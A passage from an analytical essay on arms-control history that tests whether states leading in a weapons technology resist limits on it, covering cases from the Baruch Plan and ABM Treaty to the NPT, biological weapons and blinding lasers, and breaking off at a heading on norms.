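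On 14 June 1946 the American financier Bernard Baruch presented his government's plan to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, from uranium mines to reactors, and its inspectors would have access to all countries. States that broke the rules would face punishment, which the permanent members of the Security Council could not veto. The plan would take effect in stages, and the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the system of control was working. Baruch said a country would not give up a winning weapon without "more than words to reassure it".

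Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first sign a convention that banned making, storing and using atomic weapons. They would destroy their bombs within three months of it taking effect, and pass laws to punish violations within six. The commission would discuss methods of supervision separately.

| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko proposal |
|---|---|---|
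| First step | International control and inspection | Ban on making, storing and using bombs |
| American bombs | Given up last | Destroyed within three months |
| Soviet bomb project | Stopped before producing a bomb | Banned, but with no inspectors to check |
| Effect on the American lead | Preserved during the transition | Erased at once |

Each government therefore proposed a ban that would have hurt its rival more than itself. In a letter to Baruch in July, President Truman compared the bomb to a gun that America should not throw away until it was sure the rest of the world could not arm against America. In August 1945, Stalin had ordered an all-out effort to build a Soviet bomb, and the work continued throughout the talks. The Soviet delegates objected to losing the veto and to foreign control of their industry, and secrecy was another reason for them to refuse inspectors.

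In December the commission approved a report based on Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the matter then stalled in the Security Council. Soviet diplomats kept calling for a ban after their country had tested its own bomb. The United States still had roughly ten times as many nuclear weapons in the mid-1950s, so the Soviet Union remained a follower. Since neither its rank nor its position changed, the case fits the claim but does not test it.

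The American refusal of Gromyko's ban is a clear example of a leader resisting a limit that would have erased its lead. It does not show that the Americans opposed limits in general, since their own plan would eventually have ended their monopoly. Even then they would have kept an advantage, because American engineers had already built bombs and could have rebuilt them faster than anyone else if the agreement had collapsed.

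### Missile defence from Glassboro to the ABM Treaty

In June 1967 President Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in Glassboro, New Jersey. Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, wanted both countries to limit defences against ballistic missiles. They argued that if one side could shoot down missiles, the other would build more to get through. Kosygin rejected the idea and, by McNamara's later account, said that defence was moral and attack immoral.

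When Kosygin refused to limit missile defences, the Soviet Union was ahead in deploying them. It was building interceptor sites around Moscow, while the United States had a programme in development but had deployed nothing. The Soviet Union was behind in offensive missiles, however, still several hundred short of the United States' 1,054 intercontinental missiles.

*The Purposes of Arms Control* explains that Johnson sought a deal because he wanted to avoid the cost of a race in missile defences while paying for the Vietnam War and his social programmes, and feared that conservatives would punish him if he held back alone. In September 1967 McNamara announced a limited system, which he justified mainly as protection against China. On 24 June 1968 the Senate voted to keep its funding. Three days later Gromyko, by then foreign minister, said that his government was ready to discuss limits on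 offensive and defensive missiles.

The timing suggests that the Soviets changed their minds because of American plans. Their response in April 1970 also suggests this. When the American delegation proposed limiting each side to one or two sites, the Soviets immediately accepted low limits in principle. They would have had less reason to accept if they had expected to stay ahead in missile defence. The builders of the Moscow system were also disappointed with it and cut it back well below the original plan, while American electronics and computing seemed likely to produce a better system.

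But the Soviet Union was also catching up in offensive missiles, and by 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. Kosygin's government may have refused to talk in 1967 because any agreement on offensive weapons would have left it behind, and agreed to talks once that was no longer true. Both explanations involve relative capability, but in different weapons. Soviet records are scarce, so it is hard to choose between them, or to rule out cost and doubts about whether the defences would work as reasons.

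American records show much more clearly how expectations affected bargaining. The Pentagon regretted the April offer when Congress seemed likely to pay for more sites, and in 1971 it demanded four American sites for every Soviet one. The delegations argued for most of a year. The Americans retreated to two for one, while the Soviets held out for equality. By then Laird and his deputy Packard wanted thousands of short-range interceptors beside American missile silos, with the Soviets still limited to their one site at Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger concluded that the Soviets would accept only equality, and the treaty of May 1972 allowed each side two sites, which the parties later reduced to one.

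The Americans still hoped to gain an advantage under equal limits. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Pentagon officials insisted on keeping the right to test some components, although they knew this would make Soviet cheating harder to detect. They also insisted on a clause that let either side withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake, which the Soviet delegates considered unnecessary. These officials saw the treaty as a way to hold back Soviet deployment until American technology and politics were ready. The treaty lasted thirty years, although some of its American supporters had never wanted it to be permanent. The United States withdrew in 2002, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

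### Multiple-warhead missiles

A missile with multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, carries several warheads and can aim each at a different place. The United States first flight-tested one in August 1968 and began deploying them in June 1970. The Soviet Union did not test its own until 1973, so the United States was almost five years ahead when the SALT negotiations began in November 1969.

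Many people in Washington wanted to trade this lead for a ban. Senator Edward Brooke campaigned to suspend the tests, and in April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging Nixon to propose that both countries immediately suspend further deployment of strategic weapons. The Pentagon wanted the new warheads because they could overwhelm Soviet missile defences and cover more targets without more missiles. Kissinger later argued that the United States could not safely have given up both MIRVs and missile defence while the Soviet Union kept building large missiles.

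The administration did offer a ban that April, on terms it had little reason to think the Soviets would accept. Both sides would stop testing and deploying MIRVs, and inspectors would visit missile sites to check. The Soviet delegates proposed banning production and deployment but allowing testing. The Americans had already tested their MIRVs and the Soviets had never flown one, so a test ban would have kept the Soviets from catching up. The Soviet version would have stopped American deployment while Soviet engineers ran the tests they needed. Neither side seriously explored a compromise, and the American proposals that August no longer included a ban.

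The United States rejected a limit that would have erased its lead in MIRVs and kept deploying them, while the Soviet Union rejected a limit that would have preserved that lead. Describing the case as an American refusal of a Soviet ban is therefore slightly misleading. The 1972 interim agreement on offensive missiles let the Soviet Union keep more launchers but did not limit the number of warheads on each, which suited the United States because it already had MIRVs.

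By 1975 the Soviet Union was also deploying MIRVs. Its missiles were larger than the American ones and could carry more warheads, up to ten on the SS-18 compared with three on the Minuteman III. American strategists came to fear that the Soviets could destroy most of the American land-based missiles with a fraction of their own force. In December 1974 Kissinger told reporters he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully in 1969 and 1970.

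If the Americans had foreseen the larger Soviet missiles and acted on the rank they expected to hold, they would probably have tried much harder for a ban. Instead, they acted as if they valued their present lead and gave little thought to how long it would last. In 1993 Presidents Bush and Yeltsin signed a treaty to remove multiple warheads from land-based missiles, but it never entered into force. Russia abandoned it in June 2002, the day after the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty took effect.

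### Anti-satellite weapons

In the late 1970s the Soviet Union had the only working anti-satellite weapon, an interceptor that entered orbit, approached its target and exploded nearby. The United States had retired its own nuclear-armed interceptors in 1975. President Carter proposed limits in 1977, and the two governments held three rounds of talks in 1978 and 1979, while American engineers worked on a new weapon in case the talks failed. The Soviet delegates wanted any agreement to cover the American space shuttle, which they suspected had a military purpose. The talks produced no treaty, and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 ended hopes of resuming them.

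By 1983 the United States was about to overtake the Soviet Union in anti-satellite weapons. The Soviet interceptor could reach only low orbits, usually had to circle the earth once or twice before reaching its target, and had failed in roughly half of its tests. The new American weapon was a small missile that an F-15 fighter could launch from high altitude and that could strike within minutes. In March 1983 President Reagan also announced research into missile defences, some of which might be based in space.

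The Soviet Union proposed a treaty against weapons in space in 1981. In August 1983 its leader, Yuri Andropov, promised not to be the first to put anti-satellite weapons in orbit as long as others refrained. His government also submitted a second draft treaty, which would have banned new anti-satellite weapons and eliminated existing ones. Reagan told Congress in March 1984 that he had found no comprehensive ban that was both verifiable and in American interests. His administration also wanted to be able to attack the Soviet satellites that tracked American warships. In September 1985 an F-15 destroyed an American satellite in a test.

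The United States asked for limits on anti-satellite weapons in 1977, when it had no working one. In 1983 the Soviet Union proposed a ban and the United States refused, although only the Soviets had a working weapon. The American F-15 weapon was about to surpass it, however, so the case fits the claim that followers propose bans and leaders refuse them only if countries are ranked by the position they expected to hold. Even by that measure, rank may not have been decisive, since Reagan distrusted arms control far more than Carter did, and the Soviets were at least as worried about his missile defences as about the F-15.

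Congress then imposed much of the restraint that Reagan had refused. From late 1985 it barred further tests against objects in space as long as the Soviets also refrained, and the administration cancelled the programme in 1988.

China destroyed one of its own satellites with a ground-launched missile in 2007, the United States destroyed one of its own with a ship-launched missile in 2008, and India followed in 2019. A Russian test in November 2021 left more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. In April 2022 the United States became the first country to promise not to carry out destructive tests of this kind. The promise covered tests of missiles that rise directly from the earth, but left the United States free to possess and develop such missiles and to jam satellites.

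That December the UN General Assembly called on all states to make the same promise, by 155 votes to 9 with 9 abstentions. Russia and China voted against, and India abstained. Of the 37 countries that had made the promise by the end of 2023, only the United States had destroyed a satellite with a missile. Russia and China objected that the promise did not restrict the weapons themselves. They preferred their own draft treaty, first proposed in 2008 and revised in 2014, which would prohibit placing weapons in space. The United States has refused that draft, arguing that it has no means of verification and does not cover weapons launched from the ground, such as the missile China had tested.

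The disagreement continued in the Security Council in April 2024, when Russia vetoed an American and Japanese resolution against placing nuclear weapons in orbit. A Russian alternative covering all weapons in space failed the next month, with seven votes for and seven against. In January 2025 President Trump ordered plans for space-based missile interceptors. The treaty proposed by Russia and China would forbid these interceptors, but the 2022 promise does not cover them.

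The United States has by far the most satellites, and therefore the most to lose from debris. This may have mattered more than its rank in anti-satellite weapons when it took the initiative in halting missile tests. It gave up little by stopping, since it had already shown that its missile worked, but the same was true of Russia, China and India.

### Present rank or expected rank

| Proposal | Ahead at the time | Expected to be ahead | Which rank fits the response? |
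|---|---|---|---|
| Russian arms freeze, 1899 | Germany on land, Britain at sea | The same, by a wider margin | Both for the refusals; expected rank for Russia's request |
| Ban on gas shells, 1899 | Nobody | Germany, judging by its industry | Neither |
| Renewed balloon ban, 1907 | France and Germany | Uncertain | Present rank, for some powers |
| Gromyko proposal, 1946 | United States | United States | Both |
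| American approach on missile defence, 1967 | Soviet Union in deployment | United States in technology | Present rank for the Soviet refusal; expected rank for the later acceptance |
| Soviet version of a MIRV ban, 1970 | United States | Unclear to American officials | Present rank |
| Soviet anti-satellite draft, 1983 | Soviet Union | United States | Expected rank only |

The refusals of 1946 and 1970 best support the simple claim that leaders resist restrictions, and the German and British responses to the Russian freeze also fit it. In each case, a state with a clear lead declined a limit that would have removed or reduced that lead. The Soviet anti-satellite draft is the clearest case where explaining a state's position requires considering the rank it expected to hold. Expected rank probably also explains the Soviet reversal on missile defence, although the growth of the Soviet missile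 force could explain it equally well.

Expected rank fits more cases partly because analysts can more easily adjust it to fit them. If a leader proposes a ban, an analyst can always say that the leader must have expected to lose its lead. There is independent evidence of what American officials expected, such as the Pentagon's changing demands on missile defence. For the Soviets in 1983, analysts infer the expectation from the weapons both sides were building. This is reasonable, but it is weaker evidence than a document in which a Soviet official stated that expectation.

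MIRVs are the main case against explaining support for restrictions by expected rank alone, without present rank. Governments do not always look ahead, and officials who have just acquired a better weapon may be especially reluctant to. Forecasts can also differ within one government, as they did over the atomic monopoly. In the American cases of 1969–70 and 1985, Congress pressed for restraint while the executive branch, which ran the weapons programmes, resisted it. The country's lead was the same for both branches, so something besides national rank must explain their disagreement.

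In 1946 and 1970 the leader also proposed a ban, and the follower refused it. The usual description of these episodes, in which followers propose bans and leaders refuse them, omits these offers. The American and Soviet delegates disagreed less about whether to limit these weapons than about which stage to limit first, and each side chose the stage at which its rival had more to give up.

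## Leaders who used limits to keep their lead

A leader can back a limit that makes its lead last longer than it would in open competition. A cap at a fixed ratio stops followers from closing the gap and spares the leader the cost of staying ahead. A ban on testing keeps followers from learning what the leader already knows, and a ban on entry lets the owners of a technology keep it while everyone else promises not to acquire it. Export controls, such as those on advanced AI chips, can also prolong a lead, and they don't require the followers' consent. Followers have to agree to a treaty, so the leader usually has to offer them something in return.

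### The Washington Naval Treaty, 1922

In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by proposing that no country build capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) for ten years. He also proposed fixing American, British and Japanese capital ship tonnage at a ratio of 5:5:3. The United States would scrap or abandon 30 capital ships, half of them still under construction, while Britain would give up 23 and Japan 17.

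The final terms were slightly looser, because Japan insisted on keeping its new battleship *Mutsu* and the United States and Britain received extra ships in return. The treaty text in Foreign Relations of the United States (*Conference on the Limitation of Armament*, 1922) set long-term ceilings of 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The parties also agreed not to transfer warships to any foreign navy, or to build ships for outsiders that exceeded the treaty's limits on size and guns, so other countries could not buy a more powerful battleship from a member's shipyards than members could have themselves.

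Britain had the largest fleet afloat. 1914-1918-online, an encyclopedia of the First World War, reports that the Japanese delegation initially put the ratio of existing British, American and Japanese strength at 147 to 100 to 70.5. Britain nevertheless accepted parity with the United States in the Washington Naval Treaty because many of its ships were becoming obsolete and it feared falling to third place if the naval race continued. It also depended on cruisers to protect its sea routes, and the treaty did not limit their total tonnage.

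The United States would have overtaken Britain if it had finished the ships it was building, but Congress was increasingly reluctant to pay for them. Under the treaty, Hughes gave up an uncertain future lead over Britain and secured the existing US lead over Japan. Britain, however, lost its lead over the United States.

The Japanese navy wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage instead of 60. Planners assumed that a fleet crossing the Pacific to attack would need to be about one and a half times as strong as the defending fleet. At 70 per cent, the Americans would have had 1.43 times the Japanese tonnage, which was slightly too little. At 60 per cent, they would have had 1.67 times, which was enough. American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams and learned that Tokyo would accept 60 per cent if pressed, so Hughes could safely insist on it.

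Japan accepted largely because, like Russia in 1899, it expected its position to worsen without a freeze. An encyclopedia article, *Washington Naval Treaty*, puts Japan's economy at 18 per cent of the American one and its capital ships at 55 per cent of the American number. The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains that Japan's chief delegate, the navy minister Kato Tomosaburo, saw that a treaty would also limit the American fleet. Kato also obtained the freeze on fortifying Pacific bases. According to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, Hughes accepted it because he believed Congress would not pay for major bases in Guam and the Philippines in peacetime.

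Kato's chief naval aide at the conference drew the opposite conclusion from American industrial power. He thought war with the United States was inevitable, so Japan had to prepare for it as fully as possible. Officers who shared this view gained influence after 1930, when a conference in London extended the limits to cruisers and other smaller ships. In 1934 Japan demanded the same ceiling as the United States and Britain, and both refused. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) points out that any party could leave the Washington treaty after about fourteen years by giving two years' notice, without stating a reason. Japan gave notice in December 1934, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936.

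By then Japan was more dissatisfied with the limits than the United States, although the United States had not built up to all of its own. In March 1934 Congress authorised enough ships to reach them, so Japan would soon have fallen further behind in practice even if it had stayed in the treaty system. In July 1940 Congress approved an expansion of the navy by about 70 per cent, which Japan could not match, as Kato had foreseen.

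At the Washington conference Britain also tried to abolish submarines, although it had one of the largest submarine fleets in the world and offered to scrap it. German submarines had come close to cutting off Britain's food supply in 1917, and submarines threatened the surface fleet on which British power depended. France refused. It had reluctantly accepted parity with Italy in capital ships, at a third of the British tonnage, and regarded submarines as an affordable defence for a weaker navy. It asked for 90,000 tons of submarines, more than twice what it had. The Americans, Italians and Japanese did not want abolition either, and the conference set no limit on submarine numbers.

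If we count only submarines, Britain was a leader that proposed to give up its lead, which the simple claim cannot explain. The offer makes sense if we compare overall naval power, because Britain would have lost a weapon it could do without, while France would have lost its best weapon against British battleships. This episode fits well with Watts's observation that established powers use law against whatever might displace them.

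### The Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The treaty still allowed underground tests, as long as no radioactive debris crossed the testing country's borders. The United States had conducted dozens of underground tests since 1957, while the Soviet Union had conducted only two.

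McNamara, already defence secretary, told the Senate that month that underground tests were harder and more expensive, and that the United States had much more experience with them. He argued that the treaty would slow Soviet progress and so prolong American superiority. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, were less enthusiastic. The Soviet Union had exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons in 1961 and was ahead in very large bombs, where the Americans could not catch up by testing underground. The chiefs supported the treaty on condition that the government tested vigorously underground, maintained its weapons laboratories and stayed ready to resume atmospheric tests.

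McNamara's testimony is good evidence that the treaty could be presented as a way to keep the American lead, but weaker evidence of why President Kennedy wanted it. The administration needed two-thirds of the Senate to vote for the treaty, and an argument about superiority was likely to appeal to sceptical senators. Kennedy also had another possible motive, because radioactive fallout had alarmed the public in many countries. He had been willing to accept a complete ban, which might have protected the American lead in warhead design even better, but the two sides could not agree on how many inspections it would need.

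American officials also expected the treaty to make it harder for countries without nuclear weapons to develop them. A country can explode its first bomb on a tower in a desert, but an underground test requires deep drilling and instruments that record the explosion before it destroys them. In March 1963 Kennedy had warned that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. China worried him most, and in July he told his negotiator in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action. Khrushchev showed no interest.

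France and China refused to sign the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. France had exploded its first bomb in 1960 but did not yet have a hydrogen bomb, which it planned to test in the atmosphere over the Pacific. President de Gaulle objected that the treaty would not reduce anyone's arsenal, and he turned down Kennedy's offer to discuss nuclear assistance in return for France's signature. The Chinese government called the treaty a fraud and proposed that all countries destroy their nuclear weapons. It tested its first bomb, in the atmosphere, fourteen months after the signing. Both governments acted as we would expect followers to act when a limit preserves the leaders' advantage.

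The treaty slowed the Soviet Union less than McNamara had suggested. Soviet engineers learned to test underground, and both superpowers carried out more tests after 1963 than before. India had signed the treaty, but could explode its first nuclear device in 1974 without breaking it because the test was underground. The treaty made it more expensive to learn from tests, but it did not stop governments that were willing to pay for underground ones.

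### The Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) closed off entry more directly. It recognises only the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China as nuclear-weapon states, because each had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other party must promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and must accept inspections of its civilian nuclear activities. In return, the treaty affirms the right to civilian nuclear technology and commits all parties to pursue disarmament negotiations in good faith, but sets no deadline for disarmament. The Soviet stockpile roughly quadrupled over the following two decades without breaking any limit in the treaty.

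Coe and Vaynman's 2015 article on the regime describes the treaty as the result of superpower collusion. In their account, most states would give up nuclear weapons if they could be confident that others would do the same, but a few want them regardless. The superpowers have to coerce these few, often their own allies. This takes substantial resources, and neither superpower will do it if the other lets its own allies acquire the bomb. The superpowers have the resources to coerce only a few states, so the system works only if most join willingly. Those willing states, in turn, depend on the superpowers to stop their neighbours from acquiring the bomb.

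Coe and Vaynman explain the timing by what the superpowers learned from experience with their allies. Until well into the 1960s, each saw advantages in letting some of its clients have nuclear weapons. France then used its new status to act more independently within NATO, and China's relations with Moscow broke down. Both superpowers concluded that nuclear-armed allies were difficult to control, and became more willing to bear the burden of enforcement. Coe and Vaynman support the theory with archival documents and with data on how the superpowers responded to states that did not join or comply.

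Four scholars assessed the argument in *Article Review Forum 68*, introduced by Maddux (2017). The historian Leopoldo Nuti thought Coe and Vaynman had the cause wrong. He argued that the Soviet Union's main worry was West Germany, and that the superpowers began to cooperate once each could destroy the other. He cited a Soviet diplomat who said that the treaty was directed against West Germany, and that an Indian or Pakistani bomb would cause no serious international tension. The Soviet Union did not criticise India after its 1974 explosion.

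American enforcement was also selective. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan made Pakistan a valuable ally, President Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, said that Washington would set aside its objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme for the time being, in a remark quoted by another reviewer, Hal Brands. These exceptions suggest that both superpowers would tolerate a new nuclear state when they had more urgent aims, though they don't refute the claim that the two colluded over the treaty.

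Finke notes that India, Pakistan and Israel never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India had the technical ability to build a bomb and had a nuclear-armed rival in China, but it had not tested in time to qualify as a nuclear-weapon state. It objected that the treaty restrained countries without weapons far more than countries with them. France and China stayed out until 1992, even though the treaty would have confirmed their status as nuclear-weapon states. They may have seen little reason to join, since they benefited from other countries' promises to remain non-nuclear without signing the treaty themselves.

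Many states without nuclear weapons wanted the NPT, which counts against describing it as a leaders' device. Ireland began campaigning at the United Nations for such a treaty in 1958, and the General Assembly unanimously approved an Irish resolution in 1961. A country that does not plan to build a bomb is safer if its neighbours can't build one. Two rivals that could both build one may prefer that neither does, as long as each can trust the other. Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, models the spread of nuclear weapons as many such local rivalries, which the superpowers can restrain with threats and bribes.

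The objection is largely correct about the motives of non-contenders, which make up most of the treaty's members. It also applies to some countries that could have competed. Sweden, for instance, worked towards a bomb for years before giving up and ratifying the treaty in 1970. West Germany, Italy and Japan hesitated and ratified only in 1975 and 1976. But a treaty can make its non-nuclear members safer and still protect the nuclear states' advantage. The best evidence on whether followers will accept being kept behind comes from the capable states that hesitated or refused.

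The NPT became stronger when only one superpower was left, although Coe and Vaynman's theory has two superpowers sharing enforcement. *A subtle call to greatness*, a study of how the parties made the treaty permanent in 1995, argues that states outside it could escape pressure during the Cold War by exploiting the rivalry between the superpowers. American dominance then allowed Washington to entrench rules that many governments considered unjust. If this is right, a single leader with a very large lead may be more effective than two leaders acting together at imposing limits that preserve a lead. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* warns that competition among the United States, Russia and China is now eroding the regime.

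### When the stronger side gave up part of its advantage

Leaders have also accepted limits that reduced their lead. Lippert (2025) asks when they do so in *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*, a Leiden University thesis. One chapter, adapted from an article written with Jordan Becker, covers 29 European agreements between rivals from 1919 to 2015, most of them on non-nuclear forces. The stronger side kept its relative advantage in 22 agreements and accepted a smaller one in the other seven, but none put the weaker side ahead.

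Lippert considers three conditions as the stronger side saw them: a stable wider international order, a dangerously unstable military balance, and a shortage of money. He expected the shortage of money to matter most, but only in combination with one of the other two. The stronger side gave up some of its advantage in all four agreements where all three conditions were present.

| Condition | Advantage shrank when condition present | Advantage shrank when condition absent |
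|---|---|---|
| Wider order stable | 4 of 21 | 3 of 8 |
| Military balance dangerously unstable | 5 of 5 | 2 of 24 |
| Money short | 5 of 9 | 2 of 20 |

These counts, which follow from Lippert's classification of each case, suggest that fear of an unstable balance matters more than cost. A stable international order does not seem to help on its own. The theory correctly predicts 23 of the 29 outcomes, while always predicting that the stronger side would keep its advantage gets 22 right.

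The four agreements that met all three conditions were the Washington Naval Treaty, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty of 1990 and the Belfast Agreement of 1998. Lippert counts Britain as the stronger party in 1922, so he records the erosion of Britain's lead rather than the preservation of America's lead over Japan. He classifies the naval balance as unstable because a country could concentrate its fleet and overwhelm a rival whose ships were dispersed.

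The INF Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to eliminate their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Soviet Union had more of them and destroyed 1,846, while the United States destroyed 846. But American missiles in Europe could reach Moscow within minutes, and the Soviet missiles covered by the treaty posed no similar threat to Washington. The CFE Treaty set equal ceilings on tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons for NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. The Pact had far more of these weapons and had insisted for years on equal cuts, which would have left it ahead. It gave up that demand as the Soviet economy weakened and relations with the West improved.

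The remaining three cases in which the stronger side made concessions were a 1922 border agreement between Soviet Russia and Finland, the Anglo-German Naval Agreement of 1935 and the 2008 ceasefire in Georgia. Only the naval agreement involved an arms race. Britain allowed Germany to increase its fleet from 14 to 35 per cent of British tonnage, a large concession given the ratio at the time. But Germany was already rearming in defiance of the Versailles treaty, and the British may have thought a promise to stop at 35 per cent was better than no limit. If so, Britain was trying to preserve as much of its lead as it could. Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939.

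The results depend heavily on judgement, because Lippert classified both the conditions and the outcomes. Lippert counts the 1935 agreement as one of the five cases of an unstable balance, but writes in the appendix only that Britain "may have" seen its own superiority as destabilising. The Belfast Agreement reduced the British military presence in Northern Ireland and had little to do with competition between the British and Irish armed forces. The sample also leaves out failed negotiations, so it cannot show how often leaders refused to give up an advantage.

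The leaders that gave up some of their lead usually had other protection outside the treaty. Lippert suggests that the Soviet Union could accept the INF and CFE treaties partly because it kept its long-range nuclear weapons, and that Britain in 1935 could also rely on its own army and on France. A leader without such protection would have more to fear from losing its lead.

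## Usefulness, rivalry and norms as other explanations

The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, when it was probably the leader in making them. In 1995 it gave up a type of laser that its army was about to buy. Neither decision fits the claim that states leading in a technology resist restrictions on it. States may give up whatever they can do without, or moral norms may sometimes outweigh military advantage.

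### Biological weapons

American scientists had worked on germ weapons since 1943. By the late 1960s the army had stocks of bacteria, viruses and toxins, as well as fungi for killing wheat and rice. In secret trials in the Pacific, aircraft sprayed live germs upwind of barges carrying caged monkeys, and the results suggested that a single aircraft could infect people over a very large area. American officials knew little about the Soviet programme, so they could not be sure of their lead, but they knew of no country with anything comparable.

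On 25 November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would destroy its biological weapons and limit its research to defences such as vaccines. He did not wait for any other country to do the same. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, and the army destroyed its stocks over the next three years.

Nixon's advisers had told him that biological weapons had little military use. Germs take days to make people ill, the wind may blow them back, and a commander can't predict how many enemy soldiers they will disable. The United States could also answer a biological attack with nuclear weapons. William Safire, Nixon's speechwriter, later recalled him saying, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em."

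Many countries that could not afford nuclear weapons could grow germs. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* says American planners plausibly also feared that hostile poor countries would acquire a "poor man's atomic bomb". On this account, Nixon wanted other governments to think biological weapons were not worth the effort. The article calls that message misleading because the secret trials had shown how many people germs could kill.

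If this account is right, the United States gave up its lead in biological weapons to protect a more valuable lead in nuclear ones. The decision would look like a sacrifice if countries were ranked by biological weapons alone. Britain made a similar calculation when it offered to scrap its submarines at the Washington conference.

The United States treated chemical weapons differently on the same day. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969) required officials to stop using the term "chemical and biological warfare" and to refer to the two programmes separately. Defense Secretary Laird had wanted this change because the old term lumped them together, according to the U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. The United States kept its nerve gas and mustard gas, promising only not to use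 lethal or incapacitating chemicals first. It also continued to use tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, arguing that the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which prohibits chemical and biological warfare, did not cover them.

Norms do not easily explain why Nixon treated the two programmes differently, because the Geneva Protocol condemned both kinds of weapon. The public was also angrier about chemicals. Critics at home and abroad objected to the herbicides in Vietnam, and in 1968 thousands of sheep had died near an army test site in Utah, apparently from nerve gas. Yet Nixon gave up the weapons that his forces were not using. Usefulness better explains which programmes he kept, though protest may explain why he reviewed them when he did.

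Britain had already proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union at first insisted on including chemical weapons, but gave way in 1971, and the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. It bans developing, producing and stockpiling the weapons, but does not provide for inspectors. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation. The American government could accept such weak terms because it had already decided to give up the weapons, whatever the Soviet Union did.

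The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The work eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, whose deaths the government blamed on contaminated meat. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

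Soviet cheating is hard to explain by usefulness, since the Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons and could have reached the same conclusion as Nixon. Soviet biologists, who had fallen behind the West in genetics, could win money for their laboratories by promising new weapons. Some officials apparently believed that the Americans were still working in secret. A follower may also gain more from racing once the leader has stopped, as in the outcome that Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. But there is little evidence that Soviet leaders reasoned this way, and a state so unlikely to be caught might have cheated even if it had been ahead.

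### Blinding lasers

By the 1980s armies were using lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and engineers knew that a similar beam could burn a person's retina from far away. Sweden and Switzerland raised the problem at a Red Cross conference in 1986, and the International Committee of the Red Cross then organised expert meetings and began to press for a ban. The United States resisted. In 1988 a US Army legal review concluded that soldiers could lawfully use lasers to blind their enemies. Supporters argued that if the law allowed killing a soldier, it could hardly forbid blinding him.

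By 1995 the US Army was preparing to buy a rifle-mounted laser. Its official purpose was to disable enemy optical equipment, but it could also blind people. In May Human Rights Watch published a report on this and other American laser programmes. Members of Congress and veterans' organisations joined the campaign. Also that year, a Chinese state company offered a portable laser for export and advertised its ability to injure eyes at two to three kilometres.

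On 1 September Defense Secretary William Perry announced that the United States would not use lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. Six weeks later the parties to the CCW adopted a protocol that bans the use and transfer of such weapons. The US Army cancelled its rifle laser that October.

Pressure on Perry from campaigners and from the Chinese laser grew in the same few months, so the timing cannot show which influenced him more. But campaigners had been making the moral argument for nine years without changing the American position, while the prospect of facing such weapons was new. The United States also had more to lose than most countries if laser weapons spread, because it relied heavily on pilots, who take years to train, and a cheap laser could blind them in a moment.

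The weapon's limited usefulness made this decision easier. A soldier who can see an enemy well enough to blind him can usually shoot him. Scharre and Lamberth cite Crootof's finding that states resist bans on weapons that offer the only means of achieving some goal, which was not true of blinding lasers. They also cite Watts's observation that weapons are harder to ban if military hospitals already know how to treat the wounds they cause. Surgeons could do little for a burned retina, so this obstacle to a ban did not apply to blinding lasers.

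The protocol also permits the most useful military lasers. Armies may still use lasers to measure distances, guide weapons, damage sensors and temporarily dazzle people, even if the beam blinds someone by accident. Scharre and Lamberth write that the ban has worked "remarkably well", and attribute this partly to its simple rule. The ban has also been easy to obey because no major army had come to depend on the weapons it forbids.

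| Weapon | American decision | Did the United States have a good substitute? |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Gave them up | Yes, nuclear weapons |
| Nerve and mustard gas, 1969 | Kept them for retaliation | Its military thought not |
| Herbicides and tear gas, 1969 | Continued to use them | Not one its commanders preferred |
| Lasers designed to blind, 1995 | Gave them up before deployment | Yes, ordinary guns |
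| Lasers for aiming and against sensors, 1995 | Kept them | No |

The United States was at or near the front in all five technologies, so its rank cannot explain why it kept some and gave up others. The decisions all fit a pattern in which it gave up the technologies it had a substitute for and kept the others. However, whether a substitute existed is partly a judgement made in hindsight, because officials who want to keep a weapon usually say that nothing can replace it.

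### Norms

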